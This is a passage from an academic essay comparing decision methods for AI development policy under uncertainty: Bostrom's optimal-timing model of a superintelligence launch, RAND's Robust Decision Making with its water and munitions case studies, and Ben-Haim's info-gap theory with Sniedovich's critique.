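The 97% threshold drops to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. The 97% figure also assumes that the thousandth year from now is worth as much as the next one. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the threshold to 44%, and assuming that life after the launch is also twice as good raises it to 72%.

"Now or never" is an artificial choice, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, at a continuous rate $r$. People meanwhile die at a rate $m_0=1/40$, which would fall to $m_1=1/1400$ after a successful launch. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

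$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would improve the odds of a successful launch by about 2.4%, while each person would have about a 2.5% chance of dying during the year. Society should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes half the risk each year, $p^*$ is about 3%, and the waits are 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years from 50%.

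If safety research removes only 1% of the risk a year, $p^*$ is 69%, and society should launch at once even with a 50% chance of extinction, because waiting lowers the risk so slowly. This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At a 3% rate, the best wait in the same case is 29 years.

The paper's best-known recommendation comes from a more detailed version, in which the speed of safety research changes over time. Before anyone can build the system, research removes 5% or 10% of the risk a year. Bostrom assumes that once the system exists and researchers can study it directly, this rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the following year. It returns to 5% or 10% for five years and then falls to 2%. He also assumes 3% discounting, life twice as good after a launch, and mild risk aversion about length of life.

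Under these assumptions, the first sixteen months of work with a finished system remove 48% of the risk, while five years of earlier work at 5% a year remove only 23%. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to the capability and pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is five years away by default and earlier research removes 5% of the risk a year. If the initial risk is 20%, a strategist who could skip those five years should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80%, she should not hurry at all, and should pause for 2.2 years after the capability arrives.

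For someone who thinks, like Christiano, that superintelligence could arrive within a year, the most relevant case is the one in which the capability already exists. With slower later progress (5% a year), the best pause in that case is 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumed that research slows down. The advice to pause while research is fast seems sensible, but the lengths of the pauses mostly reflect his assumed schedule, which he does not derive from data.

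In another version, the strategist doesn't know the initial risk. She gives equal probability to seven levels between 1% and 99%, and learns about the risk from safety tests, which a more dangerous system fails more often. The best plan sets the launch date according to the test results instead of fixing it in advance. In the case just described, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is faster, testing shortens the wait by two years, because good results justify an earlier launch.

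Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work towards less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban. His formulas do not include these risks, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections and replies

Readers raised several objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom answered many of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to counting only people now alive. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that even people now alive want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end.

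Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex view and is worth working out separately, but that it is not his overall position. He said he had left the risk to future generations for later work. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

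One reader reran the simple timing model to measure how much this matters. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people now alive do best by waiting eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for later generations would therefore undo most of the case for hurrying.

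In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of people who die. Another objection, raised by a reader, is that the 97% threshold then applies equally to a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan abhorrent, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the plan's survivors could rebuild.

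Bostrom answered that the threshold only marks where life expectancy starts to rise, and that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. The reader replied that the comparison works just as well against the later models, at whatever risk remains when launching comes out best. That seems right, and the remaining risk is around 20% in several of those cases.

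Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the capability arrived, the best pause when the capability already exists would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80%. A reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results assume it will not happen. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. He also mentioned the danger of a war or pandemic during the wait. He gave no probability for the breakthrough, which a full expected-value calculation would need.

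### Which objections count against averaging

A strategist could accept nearly all of these criticisms and still maximise expected value. She can give extinction a lower score if she cares about future generations, and assign a probability to medical progress if she expects it. Other readers worried that only the rich would get the longer lives, or that a few people might use AI to enslave everyone else. She can add those outcomes to the calculation too, though these changes might reverse her recommendation.

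The comparison with killing a fixed share of people looks more like an objection to averaging. Jones concedes that his planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction and the death of 10% of the population as equally bad, and adds that many people would disagree and might want lower limits. The two are equal only because the planner adds up individual lives. If extinction scores worse than the sum of its deaths, the planner can rank them differently and still take averages. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is harder to include because it concerns the act, not the result. It would be equally hard to include in maximin or any other rule that ranks policies by their outcomes alone.

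Someone who refuses any increase in the risk of extinction, however small the increase and however great the benefit, rejects expected utility because her rule violates the continuity axiom. The rule is also hard to follow in practice, because every option may add some risk. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence also has dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics.

The lack of trustworthy probabilities is a stronger reason for doubt. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% reduces the optimal time to run AI from 40 years to zero. His second model partly avoids this problem, because it requires knowing only whether the risk is above or below a limit. With $\gamma=2$ and no change in mortality, experts who put the risk at 10% and at 50% would both reject the AI. If the AI halved the death rate, the limit would be 29%, and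 they would disagree.

The strategist still has to choose the curvature of the utility function, $\gamma$, and Jones does this partly by looking at the conclusions that different values lead to. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses higher values. Rejecting a utility function because of its implications is reasonable, but it means his low limits on acceptable risk partly reflect a prior judgment about how much risk is too much.

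## Robust Decision Making: testing strategies across many futures

Jones and Bostrom start from assumptions about risk and work forward to a policy, so anyone who rejects the assumptions can ignore the policy. Robust Decision Making (RDM) works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with the strategies that people are already considering and look for the conditions that would make each one fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute.

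*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two risks of predicting first and recommending afterwards. The parties may argue about the prediction indefinitely and never get to the decision, or they may accept a wrong prediction and end up with a plan that doesn't suit what happens. Better forecasts would help with both problems, but research may not bring Christiano and Narayanan to the same view of AI before somebody has to act. People who disagree about the odds may still agree on which conditions would make a plan fail, and on a change that would prevent that.

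This approach also demands less of computer models than forecasting, which needs a model that is close to the truth. An RDM analyst uses a model to work out what would follow from a set of assumptions, and runs it hundreds or thousands of times with different sets. Each complete set of assumptions is called a future. If two experts disagree about how the world works, the analyst can include futures built on each expert's view.

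### Origins in defence and climate planning

RDM comes partly from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions that an existing plan depends on and identify those that events could overturn. They then choose signposts, which are measurements that would show an assumption failing, and prepare actions to protect the assumption or limit the damage if it fails. None of this requires a computer model. RDM kept the signposts and the practice of starting from an existing plan.

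The other main source is exploratory modelling, which means running a model across a wide range of inputs instead of a single best estimate. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997), in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, used it to study how many weapons of each of three types the US would need for a campaign in south-west Asia. With the best estimate of every input, an optimising model produced a mix of 15,502 of Weapon 1, 6,960 of Weapon 2 and 5,003 of Weapon 3, which would finish the campaign in 22 days. But the recommended mix changed erratically when they altered the inputs. With Weapon 1's reliability set at 90%, 85% and 80%, the recommended number of that weapon was 12,781, 12,927 and 12,446 respectively.

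Brooks and his colleagues tried each of the three mixes at each level of reliability and found no practical difference between them. With any of the three, the campaign took about 22 days at 90% or 85% reliability and 23 days at 80%. A wider search, with every input at its best estimate, found 196 mixes that would finish in 22 or 23 days. The optimiser had been choosing between mixes on fractions of a day, so its changing choices did not have to mean that the model was faulty. Planners could therefore choose a mix that was cheaper, or less dependent on Weapon 1, with almost no effect on the length of the campaign. A Bayesian could accept all of this, since options with nearly equal averages are nearly equally good, but a report that gave only the best mix would have omitted these alternatives.

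In another early test, in 1996, Lempert, Bankes and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger compared two fixed climate policies, doing little about emissions and stabilising them, with an adaptive policy that changed course as people observed the climate and the economy. Their futures included abrupt climate change and technical breakthroughs that made cutting emissions cheap. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions held and could fail badly elsewhere, while the adaptive policy avoided large errors. An adaptive policy can be expected to do this if the observations come early enough to act on. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) demonstrates the method by searching for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

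### The procedure, step by step

A study for a Californian water supplier shows how the steps fit together. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale in a region that was changing quickly from farmland to cities. Its 2005 plan depended on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

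The parties begin by agreeing on what to include in the analysis. RDM analysts sort these items into four lists, known as XLRM: uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R), and measures of success (M). The relationships are the model that connects actions to results.

| List | Contents in the water study |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Future climate, success in meeting the recycling and groundwater goals, cost of imported water, use of water-saving technology |
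| Levers | Recycling, refilling aquifers, storing surplus water for dry years, helping customers use less |
| Relationships | A computer model of the region's water system |
| Measures | Cost of carrying out the plan, plus the cost of any shortages |

The uncertainties include whether the agency will meet its own goals. An AI strategist would have the same reason to include whether laboratories will obey a new rule, since a policy that works only with full compliance may fail simply because some laboratories don't comply.

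Next, the analysts run each strategy through many futures. RAND tested the 2005 plan in 200 of them, up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, and this happened in about 120 futures. The futures covered a range of assumptions, and the count did not depend on anyone agreeing how likely each one was, so it doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

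The analysts then need a way to summarise each strategy's results. If there are $N$ futures $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and the strategy must score at least $r$, one measure is the share of futures in which it does so:

$$S_r(a)=\frac{\text{number of futures } f_i \text{ in which } u(a,f_i)\ge r}{N}$$

The 2005 plan met its cost limit in about 80 of the 200 futures. The share of futures in which a plan meets its requirement is a satisficing measure, since doing better than required earns no extra credit and a narrow failure counts the same as a disaster. Info-gap theory also relies on a requirement, and Jim Hall, Lempert and others later compared it with Robust Decision Making on a climate problem.

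Analysts can instead calculate each strategy's regret in every future, which is how far it falls short of the best strategy in that future. Regret does reflect how large a failure is, and it needs no fixed requirement. But analysts must still reduce each strategy's $N$ regrets to a single number that people can compare. They can use the largest regret, which lets one extreme future determine the result, or the level that regret stays below in, say, 90% of futures. Both this percentile and the share $S_r$ weight every future in the sample equally. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have asked whether such methods rely on hidden probabilities.

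### Finding the conditions that break a plan

A list of 120 failures is not much help to a manager, so analysts look for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. This step is called scenario discovery. Analysts first have to decide what counts as a failure. The water agency used a fixed cost limit. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies the technique to reducing stress among people in Copenhagen, describes scenario discovery as a search for conditions in which a policy does worse than its alternatives. By that definition, a plan that misses its target doesn't fail if every other plan does worse.

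The usual algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box that contains all the futures. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, such as the futures with the most rain, and each time removes the slice that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. Analysts judge the result by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}},\qquad \text{density}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all futures in the box}}$$

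A description with high coverage misses few failures, and one with high density includes few false alarms. Raising one usually lowers the other. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial modelled on work by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert, starts with 882 futures, of which 89 are the ones to explain. A box around all 882 has a coverage of 100% but a density of only 10%. The first box the algorithm finds contains 45 futures, all among the 89, so its density is 100% but its coverage is only 51%.

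That box also restricts six uncertainties at once, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy planners, gives a simpler example, in which ranges for just the gas price and the cost of solar power cover 85% of the relevant cases. No formula determines how much coverage to give up for a simpler description. According to Lempert (2020), the software therefore offers many boxes with different mixes of coverage, density and ease of interpretation, and the user chooses among them.

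In the water study, three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs. The 2005 plan would do poorly if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of it that soaked into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported supplies by more than expected. Unless all three happened together, the plan should do reasonably well. An ordinary sensitivity test, which changes one assumption at a time, would probably have missed this.

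The search can only find weaknesses within the ranges the analysts chose. If RAND had not tested precipitation declines of more than 5%, it could not have found this combination. The search would also miss a structural error shared by every version of the model, so RDM gives only limited protection against misspecification.

### Adaptive plans and signposts

Once analysts know what makes a plan fail, they can try to fix it. RAND compared the agency's 2005 plan with six alternatives. Some were static, with a fixed schedule of investments over 25 years. Under the others, which were adaptive, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had grown beyond a preset threshold. The gap served as the signpost, a measurement agreed in advance that triggers a change of plan.

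| Plan | Futures out of 200 in which costs were too high |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan as written | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with updates every five years | About 30 |
| The same, with more recycling and dry-year storage at once | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every near-term improvement, no updates | Almost none |

The agency chose the plan that failed in 25 futures. It could have avoided nearly all the failures by making every improvement immediately, but that would have been much harder. RAND had no good figures for the cost of these improvements and ranked the plans by difficulty instead, so the managers had to judge the final trade-off themselves.

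Most of the gain came from the updates, which removed about 90 of the 120 failures without changing anything the agency did in the near term. Lempert and colleagues say the study also helped the agency build support among customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because people who do not expect less rain can still accept a plan that responds if supplies fall short. However, the researchers were assessing their own work, and the failure counts come from the model they used to design the plans.

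A signpost is useful only if it warns people in time to act and they then act. A water shortage develops over years, so the agency could reasonably expect to catch it by checking every five years. Stopping rules for AI development may not work as well, since alignment could fail without any visible warning. Agreeing on the threshold in advance also helps, because a laboratory that decides what counts as a warning after seeing its own test results will be tempted to explain them away.

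### Munitions for twenty years of campaigns

RAND returned to the choice of weapons in a Pentagon study of air-launched munitions, using the full RDM procedure. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generates possible military campaigns. They tested different stocks of munitions against many thousands of futures, each a twenty-year series of campaigns.

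Lempert and colleagues began with a broad range of strategies, then tested more promising ones. They examined how one of these, "Big+Deter-Mixed", performed in two scenarios that exposed its vulnerabilities, one "moderate" and one "extreme". They found a robust strategy, but its success depended on the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons in stock. A study of one war at a time could not have shown the effect of the replacement rules, which matter only if another campaign follows.

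The war against Iran has since provided a real example of the problem. In *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, the think tank CSIS estimates that the US has used about half its initial stock of three important munitions and about a third of several others. CSIS thinks enough remains for that war but that the danger lies in a later one, particularly with China. This supports RAND's decision to simulate a series of campaigns, although it is not evidence that the recommended stocks and rules would have done better.

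The munitions study was a proof of concept, so it produced a recommended strategy and suggestions for using RDM in defence planning, not an order for weapons. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019), a later RAND review of methods for planning new Air Force capabilities, favoured RDM but reported that workshop participants doubted that suitable models were available and that the Air Force had enough trained staff. For a first trial, RAND advised a mostly qualitative analysis, to avoid needing sophisticated or non-existent models of technologies such as quantum computing and AI. Anyone who applies RDM to AI strategy has the same problem, and without a model they cannot do the many runs that distinguish RDM from careful discussion.

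### Thresholds instead of a full prior

In the example with three AI policies, the ranking depends on the score the strategist requires. If she requires at least 40, the long pause ranks first because it alone succeeds in all three worlds. If she requires at least 50, staged development ranks first because it succeeds in two worlds, while fast development succeeds in one and the pause, which scores 40, 45 and 40, narrowly fails in all three. Since no fact about AI makes 40 or 50 the correct requirement, she should show the parties both results.

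She can also treat the probabilities as assumptions to vary. Let $p_1$ be the probability that alignment is easy, $p_2$ that it is hard with visible warnings, and $p_3$ that it is hard without them. Staged development has a higher expected score than fast development if

$$80p_1+70p_2+10p_3>100p_1+20p_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1<2.5p_2+0.5p_3$$

and a higher expected score than the pause if

$$80p_1+70p_2+10p_3>40p_1+45p_2+40p_3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 3p_3<4p_1+2.5p_2$$

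The parties can now argue about whether these two conditions hold. The optimist from the earlier example gives the three worlds probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. She will switch to staged development if her probability that alignment is easy falls below two thirds and the ratio between her probabilities for the two hard worlds stays the same. The pessimist, who gives the three worlds 20%, 20% and 60%, will switch if his probability for the world without warnings falls below 52% and he still considers the other two equally likely. They could therefore agree on a policy while still disagreeing widely about the odds.

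After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme. RAND ran a model of the scheme's costs over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues report that two of these factors mattered most in determining whether the scheme saved taxpayers money. One was the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, about twice those of 2001. The other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate.

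The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded the scheme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed Congress would not compensate the uninsured. At almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the scheme. RAND believes its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, although Congress may have had other reasons. Even so, legislators could judge an assumption about their own future behaviour much more easily than a forecast built from 17 inputs.

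Both inequalities come from the expected-value formula, so a Bayesian could present them in the same way. But she must eventually choose a prior and follow it, while an RDM analyst can stop at the thresholds and let the parties decide. Stopping there helps when every party is on the same side of a threshold or can be persuaded to cross it. If the optimist stays at 80% and the pessimist at 60%, they still want different policies.

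An RDM analyst would then try to improve the options. Staged development does badly only in the world without warnings. Suppose the strategist reverses the plan's stopping rules, so that developers may begin each new stage only after passing tests designed to expose hidden failures. This causes more delay if alignment is easy but gives some protection if there are no warnings. Say the revised plan scores 72, 68 and 30 in the three worlds. Its largest regret is 28, slightly below the original plan's 30.

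The revised plan has an expected score of 46 under the pessimist's probabilities, against 41 for the pause, so he would now support it. These scores are invented, and they assume that someone can design tests that catch at least some hidden failures. The optimist would still prefer fast development, which scores 83 under her probabilities, against about 69 for the revised plan. For her to prefer the revised plan without changing her beliefs, the next revision would have to raise its score in the easy world from 72 to about 90, which means removing most of the delay.

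## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

None of the revised plans has persuaded the optimist, because fast development still scores highest under her probabilities. But she might admit that those probabilities could be wrong. She could then use info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, to work out how wrong they could be before fast development stopped being good enough. The "gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

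Ben-Haim (2016), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, recommends satisficing, which means aiming to meet a requirement rather than to get the best result, and choosing the option that would still meet it if the model were badly wrong. He thinks picking the best predicted result is a mistake under severe uncertainty, because even a model that includes probabilities may be "grievously wrong", especially about rare events. He also thinks people often need less than the maximum they say they want. For example, stockbrokers may promise to maximise their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having beaten other brokers.

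Ben-Haim expects such errors partly because of an argument he takes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. People act on what they know, and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow, so no model of past behaviour can fully predict future behaviour. AI policy seems a clear case, since its results depend on research that nobody has done yet. A Bayesian can accept all this and still assign rough probabilities. Ben-Haim (2025) says in *Info-Gap Theory* that the search for better outcomes should guide decisions, but he objects to choosing an option for a predicted outcome that might not happen if the estimates are slightly wrong.

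### The estimate, the sets and the requirement

The analyst starts from a best estimate $\tilde{x}$ of whatever she does not know, which may be a number, a curve or a set of probabilities. Around it she draws sets $\mathcal{U}(h)$ of values that differ from the estimate by no more than $h$, which Ben-Haim calls the horizon of uncertainty. At $h=0$ the set contains only the estimate, and every larger set contains all the smaller ones:

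$$\mathcal{U}(0)=\{\tilde{x}\},\qquad \mathcal{U}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{U}(h')\ \text{ whenever } h<h'$$

She does not state how large the error really is, or how likely any value in a set is. She does have to state a requirement $r$, the lowest result she can accept. If $R(a,x)$ is the result of option $a$ when the true value is $x$, the robustness of the option is the largest $h$ at which even the worst case in the set meets the requirement:

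$$\hat{h}(a,r)=\max\Big\{h:\ \min_{x\in\mathcal{U}(h)}R(a,x)\ \ge\ r\Big\}$$

She then chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

Errors can also be lucky. For a windfall $w$, a result better than the estimate predicts, the opportuneness function gives the smallest error that would make it possible:

$$\hat{\beta}(a,w)=\min\Big\{h:\ \max_{x\in\mathcal{U}(h)}R(a,x)\ \ge\ w\Big\}$$

Here a low number is good, because a small error in the right direction would be enough.

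The theory grew out of engineering, and the opening example in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) is a beam resting on a support at each end. The engineer estimates a load of $\tilde{\varphi}$ per metre, but the true load may differ from this by up to $h$ at any point. The largest bending moment in a beam of length $L$ is then $(\tilde{\varphi}+h)L^2/8$, and the beam fails if this exceeds a critical value $M_c$. Its robustness is therefore

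$$\hat{h}=\frac{8M_c}{L^2}-\tilde{\varphi}$$

Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre and the critical moment is 3,000 newton-metres. The robustness is 500 newtons per metre, so the beam is safe even if the load is 50% above the estimate along its whole length. With a critical moment of 2,000 newton-metres, the beam would just carry the estimated load and its robustness would be zero. Similarly, a policy has zero robustness if the strategist requires exactly the result that her estimate predicts, because any unfavourable error will leave her short.

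### How the ranking of the three policies reverses

The optimist gives the three worlds probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Suppose a share $h$ of that probability could really belong anywhere. The sets are then

$$\mathcal{U}(h)=\{(1-h)\,\tilde{p}+h\,q:\ q \text{ is any set of probabilities for the three worlds}\}$$

In the worst case, the whole misplaced share belongs to the world where the policy scores lowest. Fast development has an expected score of 83 under the estimate and a lowest score of 0. The corresponding scores are 75 and 10 for staged development, and 40.75 and 40 for the pause. The worst-case expected scores are therefore

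$$\text{fast: } 83(1-h),\qquad \text{staged: } 75-65h,\qquad \text{pause: } 40.75-0.75h$$

Setting each expression equal to the requirement and solving for $h$ gives the robustness, which cannot exceed 100%. In the table, "fails" means the policy does not meet the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right.

| Required expected score | Fast development | Staged development | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
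| 80 | **3.6%** | fails | fails |
| 60 | **27.7%** | 23.1% | fails |
| 50 | **39.8%** | 38.5% | fails |
| 43 | 48.2% | **49.2%** | fails |
| 40 | 51.8% | 53.8% | **100%** |
| 30 | 63.9% | 69.2% | **100%** |

Fast development is the most robust policy for requirements above about 46.1, and staged development is the most robust between about 40.4 and 46.1. Below about 40.4, the pause is the most robust, although staged development is equally robust at a requirement of 10.

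The ranking reverses because the policies lose value at different rates. Fast development starts 8 points ahead of staged development but loses 0.83 points for every 1% of misplaced probability, while staged development loses 0.65, so the two are level when 44% of the probability is misplaced. Fast development therefore tolerates more error when the requirement is so demanding that both policies fail before that point, and staged development tolerates more when the requirement is lower. The pause loses almost nothing and overtakes staged development at 53%.

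Ben-Haim sees this reversal as a merit. He is thinking of what he calls an innovation dilemma, a choice between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. People should switch if the familiar option is clearly inadequate and keep it if it is clearly good enough. Only a rule that considers what they need can give both answers.

But small changes in the requirement can greatly change a plan's robustness. Lowering the requirement from 40.75 to 40 raises the pause's robustness from zero to 100%. Staged development also leads only narrowly in the middle band, where it is always less than two percentage points ahead of fast development.

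Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options of similar robustness. The best-case expected scores are $83+17h$ for fast development, $75+5h$ for staged development and $40.75+4.25h$ for the pause. Fast development could reach a windfall of 90 if 41% of the probability is misplaced, while the other options could never reach it. At a requirement of 43, his tie-breaker would therefore probably favour fast development, which is one percentage point less robust but is the only option whose expected score could exceed 80.

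### Exploring outward from a bad estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician in Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision-making". His main objection is that the analysis is local. Ben-Haim offers the theory for cases in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Yet the analyst works outward from that guess and stops at the first failure, so values further away have no effect on how plans are ranked. Sniedovich (2011), in *Review # 26*, calls this region "No Man's Land". Engineers have used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since the 1960s, but for small disturbances around a value they had reason to trust.

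Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 1,000 and the best estimate is 50. Plan A works if the true value is between 30 and 70. Plan B works everywhere except between 60 and 65. A's robustness is 20 and B's is 10. An info-gap analyst therefore prefers A, even though A works over only 4% of the range and B works over 99.5% of it.

The policy example has a milder version of this problem. At a requirement of 50, fast development is slightly more robust than staged development. But if every way of dividing the probability among the three worlds counts equally, staged development meets the requirement in 62% of cases and fast development in 31%.

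The choice of starting point matters just as much. If an analyst starts from the pessimist's probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, no policy is more robust than the pause at any requirement the three policies can meet. With equal probabilities, staged development is the most robust policy for requirements above about 41.2, and fast development is never the most robust. The experts who disagreed about the probabilities would therefore disagree about where to start. *Review # 21* (2010), another of Sniedovich's critiques, illustrates the problem with a plan that works almost everywhere, but whose robustness can be large, small or zero depending on where the estimate falls.

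Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that the horizon of uncertainty is unknown and the uncertainty sets usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a neighbourhood of the estimate. The analyst works out how wrong the estimate could be before the plan fails, rather than assuming it is right. Ben-Haim later added that high robustness justifies confidence over a wide area around the estimate, but low robustness justifies it only nearby.

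This is a good answer when the robustness is very high. The pause has an expected score of at least 40 whatever the probabilities of the three worlds, so if the required score is 40, the estimate hardly matters. The answer is poor for plans A and B because, however large the sets can grow, the analyst stops examining a plan once it has failed and never learns that B works nearly everywhere else. In the policy example, the sets also can't grow without limit, because no more than 100% of the probability can be misplaced. Ben-Haim acknowledges this exception for probabilities in a footnote.

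Small errors are often more likely than large ones, which is a sensible reason to prefer the plan with the larger radius. But this reason relies on a judgement about likelihood, and info-gap analysis is supposed to work without such judgements.

### Maximin with a different input

Sniedovich also argues that the theory is not new. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, presents it as a simple case of maximin, Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. The proof is short. Imagine a game in which the strategist chooses a policy $a$ and a horizon $h$, and an opponent then chooses the worst value in $\mathcal{U}(h)$. She wins $h$ points if the policy still meets the requirement, and loses infinitely many if it does not:

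$$\max_{a,\,h}\ \min_{x\in\mathcal{U}(h)} f(a,h,x),\qquad f(a,h,x)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } R(a,x)\ge r\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Her best move is to choose the most robust policy and the largest horizon it can survive, which is exactly what info-gap theory recommends.

Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap decision in maximin terms, but argues that the two rules require different knowledge. Someone who applies maximin to the outcomes must know how bad things could get, while an info-gap analyst need only know what result is acceptable and does not assume any overall worst case. Ben-Haim thinks people who understand a situation poorly are more likely to know what they need than what is possible.

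The two rules can also disagree even when the decider knows how large the error could be. Suppose the strategist believes that up to half the probability could be misplaced. The worst-case expected scores are then 41.5 for fast development, 42.5 for staged development and 40.4 for the pause, so maximin favours staged development. If she needs an expected score of at least 60, info-gap theory favours fast development, which still reaches 60 with up to 28% of the probability misplaced, compared with 23% for staged development. Neither policy can guarantee 60 if half the probability is misplaced, but Ben-Haim would still choose the one that guarantees it over a wider range of errors.

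Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap theory is "not a worst-case analysis" is misleading, since the analyst takes the worst case within every set. Ben-Haim is right that the difference in inputs can change the decision, but the change isn't always an improvement. A strategist who needs a score of 60 chooses fast development without considering how badly it could fail. Its worst score is 0, which means disaster in this example, and she would have had to consider that score if she had used maximin.

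### When robustness can stand in for probability

Ben-Haim's most ambitious claim is that the more robust option is sometimes also the one more likely to meet the requirement. A decision-maker can then maximise her probability of success by choosing the more robust option, without knowing that probability. He calls robustness a "proxy" for probability in such cases.

In the simplest case, one option has a predictable result. The pause scores between 40 and 45 in each of the three listed worlds, so it is certain to succeed if the strategist needs a score of 40. If she needs 50, it is certain to fail, and every other option is at least as likely to succeed. She can reach both conclusions without knowing the probability of any world.

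The comparison is less obvious when both options are uncertain. Suppose a laboratory expects a familiar testing programme to cost \$100 million, with a typical error of \$10 million, and a new one to cost \$90 million, with a typical error of \$20 million. With a budget of \$120 million, the familiar programme can absorb an overrun of twice its typical error, and the new one can absorb only one and a half times its own. With a budget of \$105 million, the familiar programme can absorb half its typical error, and the new one three quarters. If the two cost distributions have the same shape, scaled to their typical errors, the programme that can absorb the larger multiple of its typical error is also more likely to stay within budget.

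If the distributions are normal and the typical errors are their standard deviations, the familiar programme has a 98% chance of staying within the larger budget and the new one has a 93% chance. With the smaller budget, the chances are 69% and 77%. The laboratory could have made the right choice both times without calculating these chances or knowing that the distributions were normal. It did need to know the relative sizes of the typical errors, which is a lot to know about a programme nobody has tried.

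In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim (2016) proves a more general theorem with two main conditions. The result must depend on a single uncertain number and never change direction as that number rises. The sets must also be "coherent" with the true probabilities, which he describes roughly as an overlap in information.

Coherence is automatic if neither the sets nor the probabilities depend on which option the decider chooses. Suppose one safety plan takes 10 months, another takes 14, and the only unknown is when a dangerous system will arrive. The shorter plan is both more robust and more likely to finish in time. But it succeeds whenever the longer one does, so choosing it doesn't require info-gap theory.

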